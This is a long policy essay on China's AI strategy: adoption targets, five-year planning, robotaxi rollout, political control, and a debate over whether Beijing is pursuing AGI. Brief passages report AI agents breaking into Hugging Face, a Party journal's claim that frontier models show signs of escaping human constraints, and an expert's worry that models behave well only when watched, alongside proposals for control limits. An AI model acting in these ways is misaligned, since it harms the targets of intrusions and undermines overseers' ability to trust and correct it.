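In July 2017 the State Council published China's first national AI plan, under which the country was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, when its core AI industry would be worth 1 trillion yuan. The State Council also expected AI to help the authorities detect changes in the public mood, and called it irreplaceable for maintaining social stability.

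AI Plus moved the emphasis to spreading the use of AI. The name comes from Internet Plus, a 2015 programme in which AI was only the eleventh item. The new directive covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wanted drones and robots on farms, AI teachers in schools, help with diagnosis in local clinics, and AI in disaster response and law enforcement. It asked officials to assess the risk to jobs and steer innovation towards fields that create them. It also supported work on chips, very large computing clusters, better models and open-source software, so AI Plus still includes the most advanced research. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes AI Plus as an umbrella strategy rather than a single funding programme.

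### What the 70% and 90% measure

The directive's best-known targets are an "adoption rate of new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Terminals are devices with AI built in, such as phones, cars and robots, and agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The State Council did not say what total the percentages are based on.

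Commentators interpret the first target differently. Geopolitechs explains it as more than 70% of people in China, while Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, writes of 70% "penetration" by devices, agents and applications. The Chinese term, *yingyong pujilü*, means roughly "how widespread use has become", so it does not settle which interpretation is correct.

How hard the target is to meet depends heavily on what is being counted. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has written that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026. That is a little over a third of the population. If the target refers to people, nearly as many again would have to start using AI by 2027. If it refers to new phones and cars, manufacturers could meet it by adding an AI assistant to everything they sell, whether or not anyone used it.

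### The five-year plan of March 2026

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, sets priorities for the whole economy until 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford University collection of expert comments, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that researchers also noticed more confidence among Chinese policymakers than five years earlier, when they still worried about falling too far behind the United States.

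The plan puts the Party's leadership first among its core principles and keeps economic development as the "central task". In the translation by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, it openly describes sluggish demand, an ageing population and indebted local governments. It calls for using AI to raise productivity and improve government, and for building a national network of computing centres, with hardware and software that China controls. It briefly mentions AGI as something to explore. Janes, a defence publisher, notes that the armed forces are to move towards "intelligentised" warfare.

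The planners wrote partly in response to the United States. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society noted in the DigiChina forum that the previous plan predated the broad American controls on chip exports and the boom in generative AI. He found the new plan more concerned with security and breaking bottlenecks. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, thinks the controls also pushed the government to get more use out of the hardware it already had.

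The economic competition is only partly state-led. China sets targets for AI adoption and backs them with money, but its planners were responding to American restrictions on chips rather than to American progress in using AI. The 70% and 90% targets do not depend on how much Americans use AI.

China has continued to pursue self-reliance through at least one loosening of those restrictions. When the Trump administration allowed Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, Arcesati observed that Xi was "not exactly jubilant". The Chinese government continued to encourage data centres to use Chinese chips. An inherited preference for self-reliance would explain this, but so would ordinary caution, since Washington could withdraw permission again.

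### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with his fullest recent statement on AI. In Xi (2026), *Full text*, he compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and called it a "new engine of world economic growth". He asked governments to keep AI "always under human control" and objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, evidently referring to American export controls. He also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised to let 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system.

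Xi reported that the core industries of China's smart economy were already worth at least 1 trillion yuan. If officials still counted the same things as in 2017, China would have reached its 2030 target about four years early. However, the category has been renamed, and officials decide which businesses belong to it.

Xi was speaking to foreign delegations, so the speech is better evidence of how he wants other countries to see China than of how he would choose between competing aims. He said AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo performance. Four months earlier, the five-year plan had called for China to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition". Chorzempa noted the plan's military metaphors, such as storming fortified positions, and found its emphasis on acceleration strikingly similar to that of America's AI Action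 Plan. The two governments differ more over the role of the state than over whether they are competing.

### How targets reach companies

Central targets are mainly signals. Arcesati explains that they show Party officials and firms where Beijing expects them to direct their efforts, while provinces and ministries write more detailed plans. Chongqing, a southwestern municipality of about 32 million people, published its AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), two weeks after Xi's speech. The plan copies the 90% target and adds a goal of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the city's smart economy by 2030. That is a quarter of Xi's current figure for the whole country, though Chongqing has only about 2% of the population. The national total will probably grow, but if many local governments plan on this scale, some are likely to miss their targets.

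Local governments also compete for engineers and investment. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) explains the system with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". Computing centres are part of what the government provides. Since 2022, planners have used the East Data, West Computing programme to steer data centres towards western and inland regions such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheap. China has about twice the energy capacity of the United States, which makes large data centres easier to power.

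The state influences companies largely through prices. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, told the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry had proposed that officials discount the price of domestic products by 20% when comparing bids. Energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs at some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The model developer Zhipu adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the five-year plan was final, because compatibility had become a practical requirement for large public contracts. Sun concludes that officials make it cheapest for companies to do what the state wants, rather than telling them which models to build or which chips to buy.

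Some firms do what the state wants with little pressure. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, lets anyone download its models. Sun considers this a sensible commercial bet when computing power is scarce, and thinks it also helps the government promote open-source AI. The planners want leading companies to have more say over technical choices and spending in state research projects. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy at Georgetown University, takes this as a sign that an old problem is getting worse: in China, far more of the research breakthroughs come from state universities and institutes, which often fail to turn them into products.

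Companies have less freedom in what they offer the public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, providers of public generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. The rules exempt companies that use such models only internally. A technical standard issued in 2024 requires developers to test a model's answers with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The second limit prevents developers from passing with a model that refuses to discuss China at all.

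The limits can also change. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, says China tends to let a new industry grow with few rules and then intervene quickly once its risks become obvious. The early leniency helped China's internet companies, but later crackdowns frightened investors. On 1 December 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), an essay by Zhang Hongshi, the head of a provincial research academy. He argued for entry controls on high-risk uses of AI and lighter supervision of the rest. The essay shows what kind of regulation officials can comfortably discuss in public, though it did not announce a policy.

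### Robotaxis, from plan to street

Driverless taxis went through the whole process, starting well before AI Plus. Baidu, best known for its search engine, was already working on self-driving cars when the State Council issued its 2017 plan. Four months later the science ministry chose the company to lead a national platform for autonomous driving. In 2020 eleven government departments published a joint strategy for intelligent vehicles. The strategy gave the industry official support but did not make it legal to carry paying passengers in a car with no driver.

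Local governments dealt with that problem by marking out zones for experiments, authorising pilot services and gradually writing rules on liability, insurance and technical standards. Under Shenzhen's rules of August 2022, the owner or operator of a driverless car is responsible for its accidents. That same month, Wuhan and Chongqing allowed Baidu to charge for driverless rides. The State Council later included connected vehicles among the products it wanted to spread through AI Plus, and the 2026 plan called for legislation on "intelligent driving".

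Angela Zhang argues that once China's leaders consider an industry strategic, the country's hierarchy can align legislation, permits and local trials more quickly. By March 2026, she writes, robotaxis had expanded to more than 20 Chinese cities, while American regulators had allowed commercial service in only six. The American company Waymo had begun its experiments years earlier.

Her comparison may overstate China's progress, because it counts a city with a few dozen cars the same as one with a thousand, and the number of cars doesn't show whether the service makes money. It also credits the hierarchy with much that others did. Baidu had started before the central government gave it a role, and cities granted the most important permissions. The central government then promoted something that already seemed to work.

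### Chen Yixin and political control

Chen Yixin heads the ministry that runs both China's foreign intelligence and its secret police. In September 2026 he published an essay on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. In Cowhig's translation, he described AI as "the main arena of global technological competition" and said innovation should be the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement".

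Chen listed six risks and put the threat to political security first, as Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Chen wrote that hostile forces could use generative AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in large numbers. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds that he worried about Chinese users entering sensitive information into foreign AI products and foreign intelligence agencies using AI to collect data.

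These fears give the government reasons to slow AI development. Chen wanted stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks, and new laws covering research, development and use. Developers of public chatbots already have to spend time and money on political testing that American competitors don't have to do.

The same fears also give the Chinese state reasons to develop AI quickly. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems, though he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Mythos had already alarmed officials in Washington. A government that fears such models will want its own defences, and Chen responded partly by asking for more research on AI chips and software.

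Political control also creates demand for AI. Under AI Plus, local authorities are to use AI for law enforcement, identifying information online and early warnings about public safety. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, argues that AI surveillance can reduce the Party's reliance on human police, although he expects people to remain too inventive and unpredictable to be fully controlled. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that the firms they hired later developed more commercial software as well. Political control therefore probably speeds up the development of surveillance and filtering tools and slows that of public chatbots. It may make little difference to industrial uses such as inspecting steel.

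The Chinese government supports open-source AI because it spreads Chinese technology, but open models are harder to control, since anyone who downloads one can remove its political restrictions.

Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, reads Chen's essay as evidence that the Party worries mainly about keeping political control. He contrasts this with the heads of American AI companies, who were then calling for slower research on the most advanced models. The contrast fits Chen's priorities but is too sharp for Chinese officials in general. Xi had spoken in July of keeping AI under human control. The state news agency Xinhua, in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), explained that he wanted AI to run both fast and steadily, and denied that safety meant putting it in shackles. Officials can use this formula to support both speed and control, but it includes no rule for choosing between them.

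### Waste and weak returns

Chinese documents make the system look more coherent than it is. Arcesati finds a "techno-solutionist" outlook in the Party, whose leaders expect AI to help with crime, protests, ageing, weak consumption and climate change. Some of these aims conflict. The State Council wants both faster automation and more jobs, but rapid automation may compensate for a shrinking workforce in one industry and put people out of work in another. Murphy finds that the five-year plan lacks specifics. For example, it calls for sharing more data from state research with companies but does not specify who will choose the companies.

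Local governments have also wasted money trying to do what Beijing asked. Schaefer writes that they raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often without considering electricity supply or demand for computing power. State agencies and state-owned companies have long preferred to keep their own servers. A state-backed research institute puts China's use of cloud computing at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. This low cloud use helps explain why many small centres compete for the same scarce chips, though the figure doesn't measure how many machines stand idle.

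The planners now want "orderly" construction of data centres and a national network that sends work to those with spare capacity. But local officials had been responding to the government's own signals. Officials can easily meet a capacity target by building data centres, and they may be able to meet an adoption target just as easily by buying software that few people use.

Economic gains are harder to produce. Arcesati points out that many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit and that the local governments joining AI Plus are short of cash. She would judge the programme by output per worker in each industry rather than by the number of robots. But output per worker could rise without fixing what the planners themselves call "strong supply and weak demand", because a factory that uses AI to make more goods with fewer workers still has to find buyers.

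## Is China trying to build artificial general intelligence?

Several leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. The Chinese government funds some AGI research, but it has not made AGI a national target, as it has AI adoption, and there is no public sign that it is concentrating money and computing power on building AGI. Experts disagree about how much this proves and interpret the same documents differently. Official Chinese writing about advanced AI became more urgent during 2026.

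### A term with two meanings

Part of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks instead of one. The Politburo first used the term in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when it called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It may have meant chatbots or machines as capable as people.

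In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, presented the evidence as a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic pointed out that Party media usually explain an important announcement afterwards. A couple of months after the Politburo meeting, a commentary in the *People's Daily* contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI and described general-purpose AI as still in its early stages. The industry ministry then made AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. It described projects for data centres with 1,024 chips each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

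Depending on whether a researcher always translates the term as "general-purpose AI" or as "AGI", they will therefore find almost no AGI programmes in China or find them all over the country. Budgets and the details of what officials fund are better evidence than how often they use the term.

### The case that Beijing is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. They relied mainly on two Chinese policies. One was AI Plus, which the government expanded after Chinese models had come close to the best Western ones. The other was a 2024 reform resolution, which Xi Jinping helped draft, on how China should develop its economy and overcome its dependence on foreign technology.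 They wrote that most influential Chinese policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and considered current methods promising but probably inadequate. They also found no sign of major investment in an AGI project like the Manhattan Project.

The resolution is weak evidence, because nobody would expect a plan for the whole economy to dwell on AGI. The lack of a visible project is stronger evidence, even though the original Manhattan Project was secret, because training frontier models takes very large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also cited China's growing interest in AI safety, including an association of leading Chinese institutions that launched in February 2025 and proposed international cooperation on AI risks. That interest seems genuine, but it doesn't show that China is holding back, since American companies also study safety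 while racing.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, puts more weight on how leaders think. He told the journalist Derek Thompson that Xi sees AI as a technology that improves a huge number of industries, while Americans judge every new result by whether it brings AGI closer. Chinese leaders, he argued, don't look at new evidence with AGI in mind. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, summarised this as a "polytheistic" view in which AI is one important bet among several. That summary understates Sheehan's point that AI is now by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most.

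Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, has likewise described a government concerned mainly with using AI in industry. But Thompson cites one of Chan's posts to support the claim that Chinese researchers are publishing more about "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention.

Other evidence concerns how fast the government wants AI to advance. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who leads the Party's commission on science and technology, promised that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". Baidu was ready to demonstrate a version of its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but waited months for regulators to finish their rules and license it for the public. ChinaTalk's sceptic took the delay as a sign that the government would accept slower progress for the sake of control. But the delay was to a product's release, and Baidu could keep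 developing the model in the meantime.

### The case that it is

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that AGI has moved from a distant research topic to an explicit policy goal. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank that closely follows Chinese official documents, published the study in October 2025. The study starts with the 2017 national AI plan, in which the State Council listed mathematical models and theory for "general artificial intelligence" among the subjects for research. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that scientists should venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, he urged the Politburo to seize the initiative and win the advantage in AI.

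The study's best evidence comes from local governments and research institutes. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which was to build agents with people's core mental abilities. In 2023 the city published measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI". The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024, and Shanghai announced its own AGI programme the following year. In these cases "general-purpose AI" would be a poor translation, because officials were paying researchers to work towards human-like intelligence.

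But the sums were probably modest. The study gives no total for spending on AGI. Its examples include an AI competition in Inner Mongolia that attracted more than 120 companies and one in Anhui whose winners could receive provincial subsidies, some worth millions of dollars. According to ChinaTalk, an earlier national AI "megaproject" cost only about $300 million, which the government divided among dozens of small research projects.

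Elsewhere, the Jamestown Foundation study reads AGI into official statements that do not mention it. It treats Xi's 2018 speech as presupposing AGI "even if the term itself was not used", and argues that the AI Plus directive effectively made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. But a phone with an AI assistant, which is not AGI, could count towards the directive's adoption targets. The study also cites a speech by Alibaba's chief executive as a sign of what the Party-state now believes. Alibaba has its own reasons for wanting AGI, so the speech is evidence of the company's views, not the Party-state's.

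The study argues more persuasively that Chinese planners do not think they must choose between wider use of AI and better models. They expect applications to bring in money and public support, and research to free China from foreign technology. The AI Plus directive covers both. A government can therefore spend most of its effort on applications and still leave open the option of pursuing AGI later. This is a reasonable description of Chinese policy, but such a policy falls short of a race, in which the government would have to hurry because of what a rival was doing.

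Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that he was "an outlier" in thinking that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, more seriously than most people believe. He based this on the goals that DeepSeek and Moonshot have announced and on what other developers have told investors in earnings calls. He is often placed on the same side as the Jamestown study, but his claim is about companies, so Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could accept it without changing their view of the government.

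### What the companies say they are building

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is the clearest case of a Chinese developer trying to build AGI. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of Liang's closed meeting with investors in May 2026 showed that he was devoted to building it. Liang had a reason to sound ambitious if he wanted their money, but he had already made AGI the company's goal when DeepSeek had no outside investors.

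In early 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, named AGI as the company's ultimate goal and defined it as AI able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. He gave a commercial reason, arguing that AGI would create the largest industry on earth because wages make up about half of the world's output. By September, according to the Jamestown Foundation, he was calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

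Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, has spoken of researching superintelligence and aiming to lead the world. In *Trump on superintelligence*, Jacques Thibodeau (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Wu's speech and Tang's remarks don't fit that impression well, although executives may talk about superintelligence without expecting to build it soon.

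Others have been more doubtful. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, argued that the best AI of the time was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to reach it. The start-up 01.AI stopped building large general models.

Even the ambitious companies don't necessarily expect to build AGI first. Chorzempa thinks they see themselves as "fast followers" who can let American companies solve the hard problems of alignment and security and then build on the results. This strategy makes sense if several companies will eventually sell AGI, but it would be a poor one for anyone who expected whoever built AGI first to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

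The state has some financial ties to these companies. State-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025. In May 2026, the same month as Liang's remarks, the state fund that finances chip-making was negotiating to lead an investment in DeepSeek, according to a Chinese trade report summarised in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). It would have been the fund's first investment in a developer of language models. The report put the financing round at $45 billion, though that may be the company's valuation rather than the amount it hoped to raise. Public money would tie DeepSeek more closely to the government, but the fund could want a national champion or a large customer for Chinese chips without sharing Liang's goal.

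Tang Jie's request to the government suggests that he doesn't think it is doing enough. In August 2026 he wrote in the *Guangming Daily*, a national newspaper run by the Party. According to a summary on the paper's website, he argued that AGI is the commanding height of future industries and that China still lags behind the international leaders. He wanted stronger policy guidance from the national government and more support for research in unexplored areas. He would have had less reason to ask for this if China already had a national AGI programme.

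### Robots and physical experience

Chinese researchers often expect to reach AGI by a different route than American companies do. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found that they tend to imagine it emerging slowly, as robots learn from the physical world. Americans are more likely to imagine software that improves itself, leading to a sudden jump in its abilities. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Qian describes the Chinese view that human-level intelligence "requires physical-world interactions".

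Local policy supports the same conclusion. Beijing's 2023 measures named systems modelled on the brain and "embodied" AI (which acts through a body such as a robot's) as possible paths to AGI. Shanghai's 2025 programme also included both.

If these researchers are right, progress depends partly on factories, sensors and time. A robot has to handle real objects, and engineers can't speed that up just by adding chips, although simulations help. A lead of a few months would matter less than in a race to build self-improving software, and a government would have less reason to fear that a rival might suddenly get far ahead.

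The embodied route also makes Chinese policy harder to interpret. A factory that installs robots under AI Plus is adopting existing technology, but the robots also produce data that could help train more general systems. An official may fund them only to raise output while a researcher at the company sees them as a step towards AGI, and the budget entry would look the same to outsiders in either case.

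Qian suspects that both countries favour the route that suits what they already have. China has a deep supply chain for robots and too few advanced chips, while the United States has plenty of chips and less manufacturing. She warns that each may therefore fail to recognise what the other is building. Her finding is a tendency among researchers and doesn't cover every company. Zhipu's plan for a self-training model, for example, sounds much closer to the American idea.

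### How large the computing gap is

A simpler explanation for China's focus on applications is that it lacks the chips for anything else. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, compares Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It estimates that Huawei's site has only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same amount of power.

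The older figures for spending show a narrower gap, but still a wide one.

| Chinese figure | American comparison | Chinese figure as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger data centre, 2026 | Colossus 2, 2026 | about 7% of computing capacity |
| Bank of China's AI programme, announced in 2025: $28 billion a year | Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture: $100 billion a year intended | 28% |
| Alibaba's cloud and AI infrastructure, announced in 2025: $17.5 billion a year | Amazon's capital spending in 2024: $77.8 billion | 22% |

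The Chinese amounts in the spending figures ChinaTalk collected are plans, and the Bank of China's money was also meant for robotics, drones and new materials. Comparing two sites also doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, because China could have more of its computing power at smaller sites.

Huawei's chips have become more useful since then. According to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, December 2026). Answering users' requests is easier to move to new chips than training is. In a June 2026 essay in *Hongqi Wengao*, a Party journal, Yang Jianlei admitted that China had not fundamentally ended its dependence on others for high-end training chips. Even so, using Huawei chips to answer requests may free foreign chips for training, which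 could ease the shortage there too.

### Preference, scarcity or doubt

The Chinese government concentrates on applications, perhaps because its leaders prefer them, lack the chips to do anything else, or are not yet convinced that AGI is near.

If chips became plentiful, leaders held back only by the shortage should soon turn to very large training clusters and AGI, while leaders who prefer applications should not. Leaders who merely doubt that AGI is near would also keep to applications at first, and would change policy only after an advance in AI persuaded them. Since preference and doubt predict the same response to more chips, telling them apart requires looking at how leaders react to a breakthrough.

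The test works only for computing power that the state controls or subsidises. DeepSeek and Alibaba would probably use more chips to pursue AGI whatever the leadership preferred. A giant new cluster at Alibaba would therefore show that a shortage of chips had held the company back, but it would reveal little about the Politburo's aims.

A shortage of chips explains the companies' behaviour better than the government's. ChinaTalk's believer argued that American export controls had slowed China's access to the most advanced chips, and that China would build large clusters if it had them. The sceptic answered with an estimate that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024 alone, enough for several clusters of 100,000. These were scattered among many smaller data centres, many of them underused. A government in a hurry to build AGI would have tried to bring some of the chips together.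 The believer also pointed to a $47 billion round of state funding for chip-making, but the sceptic thought narrower economic or military aims could justify it just as well. The government also showed little enthusiasm for Nvidia's H200 when Washington allowed its sale, which is odd if China only needs better chips to start racing, though it could still fit a long-term plan to race on Chinese chips.

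Party writers' descriptions of AI are direct evidence of a preference for AI as a tool. Yang wrote that people really want AI to be a technical system that extends human abilities, not another kind of "mind" independent of them. He grounded this in Marxism and called AI a new tool of production. A Xinhua commentary on Xi's speech in Shanghai (2026) similarly called AI an engine of growth and a tool that people should be able to trust, and it did not mention AGI. Both descriptions apply the older belief in productive forces to AI.

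However, a shortage of chips may have helped produce the preference. Yang argued in the same essay that the foreign blockade could push China to give up the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity and find a path better suited to its strengths. He may be making the best of a situation he would not have chosen. If so, the preference could weaken once chips were plentiful, though probably slowly, since ministries and companies would have built budgets and careers around applications.

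The case for doubt rests on the advisers whom Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe and on Sheehan's account of undecided leaders. It also fits the history of Chinese AI policy. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) found that the balance between control and growth had shifted back and forth since 2017 as Chinese leaders changed their view of the economy and of China's technological position. Given that history, the leaders could change their policy again.

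By 2026, American models had become good enough at hacking to alarm officials in both China and the United States, and in July that year OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. Some official Chinese writing then became more competitive. In August the *People's Daily* published an essay by Chen Bailiang and Li Minrong (2026), who warned that AI was increasingly a winner-takes-all field in which a country that was a step slower could end up on the defensive. They wanted China to seize the commanding heights of frontier AI. But to keep up, they recommended AI Plus and letting the market play the decisive role in choosing technical routes. They feared that whoever built the dominant ecosystem first would lock in its users, which is more a commercial worry than a fear of superintelligence.

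The evidence suggests that preference and doubt best explain the state's approach, while scarcity is the main limit on the companies. Choosing between preference and doubt is harder, because the leadership has so far changed its language more than its programmes.

### The *Qiushi* article

The most striking change in language came on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026), probably a pen name, wrote that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even pose major risks to human survival.

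These two claims take up a single sentence in a long article. Before it, the author discusses fake recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons that leave commanders less time to decide. The author also argues that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, so what regulators are trying to control keeps changing. The author says that no country can manage such risks alone, but that existing international efforts are slow and fragmented, and that "individual countries" have made matters worse with export controls and exclusive clubs. The author recommends global cooperation along the lines that Xi proposed in Shanghai.

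Readers disagree about how much the warning means. According to Thibodeau, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Thibodeau notes that the article doesn't call for a slowdown, and that some Chinese readers understand the key phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as an "intelligence burst". That translation would weaken the link to recursive self-improvement but would not affect the passage on human survival.

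The warning had precedents in official media. In January, the *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng Yi (2026), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who wanted to avoid an AI "arms race" and thought it better to slow down slightly than to lead humanity into irreversible danger. China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with "better slow than sorry" in the headline. These were one scientist's views. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that more and more people regarded loss of control over AI as a real risk. Zhong criticized American policy for giving too little attention to safety, but firmly rejected refusing to develop AI. By November, the concern had reached *Qiushi*'s print edition and had grown to include human extinction.

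That progression suggests that editors close to the leadership now consider the danger a respectable subject, but it is much weaker evidence of a new policy. The warning was also useful to the Chinese government because it supported the case for international rules and against American export controls. It appeared three days before Xi met Trump, who afterwards announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. But Qing Yuan could have argued for cooperation by citing only deepfakes and cyberattacks, so diplomacy doesn't fully explain why the article also warned of a threat to human survival.

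If *Qiushi* had been announcing a new line, other Party media should have started repeating and explaining it, as they did after the 2023 Politburo meeting. Zhang Hongshi's essay in the *People's Daily*, two weeks after the *Qiushi* piece, is an early and limited test. Zhang listed systems going out of control as only one of many risks and did not mention an intelligence explosion or human survival. He recommended monitoring high-risk systems, keeping records of what they do and having people ready to step in.

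Other Chinese experts sought ways to keep developing powerful AI under supervision. Fan Yaolin (2026), a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry, argued in the *Guangming Daily* in early November that society could want AGI only if people could govern it. He was sceptical of building it first and adding safeguards later, because a model might behave well only when it detected that someone was watching. He wanted developers to build control into a system from the start, like the load-bearing structure of a building.

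Fang Binxing, an engineer best known for helping create China's internet censorship system, proposed four limits on AI at a conference on 20 November. According to *Guangming Daily*'s website (2026), he would let AI plan but not rewrite its ultimate goals, use resources but not expand them in a loop of its own, and use tools but not widen its own permissions. He would also allow recursive self-improvement, as long as the AI did not approve its own evolution. Zhipu could pursue its self-training model under that rule if a person approved each new version.

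## What other states want from AI

By the end of 2025, 95 countries had published a national AI strategy, starting with Canada in 2017. Few of them can hope to build frontier models. They want AI for growth, public services, prestige or independence from foreign suppliers. Comparing these countries with each other is also a better test of cultural explanations than comparing the United States with China. Those two differ in political system, history, wealth per head and access to chips, any of which could explain why their policies differ. If states with similar wealth and similar enemies still have different AI policies, inherited beliefs become a more likely reason.

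### Comparing national strategies

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) compared the goals, methods and principles in 74 national strategies. They found support for national AI research in 71 and for ethical use of AI in 68. Because nearly every government shares these aims, they are weak evidence of any one country's culture. The governments differed more over human rights, public participation and principles such as diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin also warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts ethical language without acting on it, so governments that use the same language may have different beliefs.

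In 2025 Stefka Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter analysed 34 strategy papers to see whether "arms race" describes what the United States, China and the European Union (EU) say they want. They found economic and security interests mixed with a desire for status, according to *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a short account by PEASEC, Schmid and Reuter's research group in Darmstadt. They preferred the term "geopolitical innovation race", in which networks of companies, governments and research institutes compete for technological supremacy while still cooperating.

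*Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, a longer summary in German by Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, reports that all three powers wavered between treating AI as a contest that only one side can win and as something from which everyone can gain. They organised research differently, with American officials praising the free market and learning from quick failures, Chinese officials directing ministries, provinces and leading companies from above, and European officials stressing regulation and legal liability. Officials occasionally brought up weapons (one Chinese paper mentions "killer bees"), but they usually described AI as a key technology for the whole economy, and they left its exact meaning open.

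The differences in how states organise research come closest to a cultural finding, though they concern habits of innovation more than beliefs about force. Schmid and her co-authors also cite mostly papers from 2017 to 2021, before the American chip controls of 2022. They note that the American government and industry have become more entangled since 2025.

In a later, gloomier study of the same three powers, *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) expect the race between the United States and China to intensify, with the EU as more of a bystander that hopes to lead on norms and standards. They too identify status as a possible motive, but Lambach worked on both studies, so the two teams are not independent.

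AI strategies can matter even when their forecasts are wrong, because governments help bring about the future they predict. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compared official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments told much the same story, in which AI was inevitable, other countries were competing for it, and national leaders had to steer it. The story is inconsistent, because nobody can steer something truly inevitable, but it gives leaders a reason to act. They then back their preferred future with money and rules. Researchers and companies adjust their plans to the funding, and ministers who have promised results come under pressure to deliver them. After some years, changing course becomes difficult.

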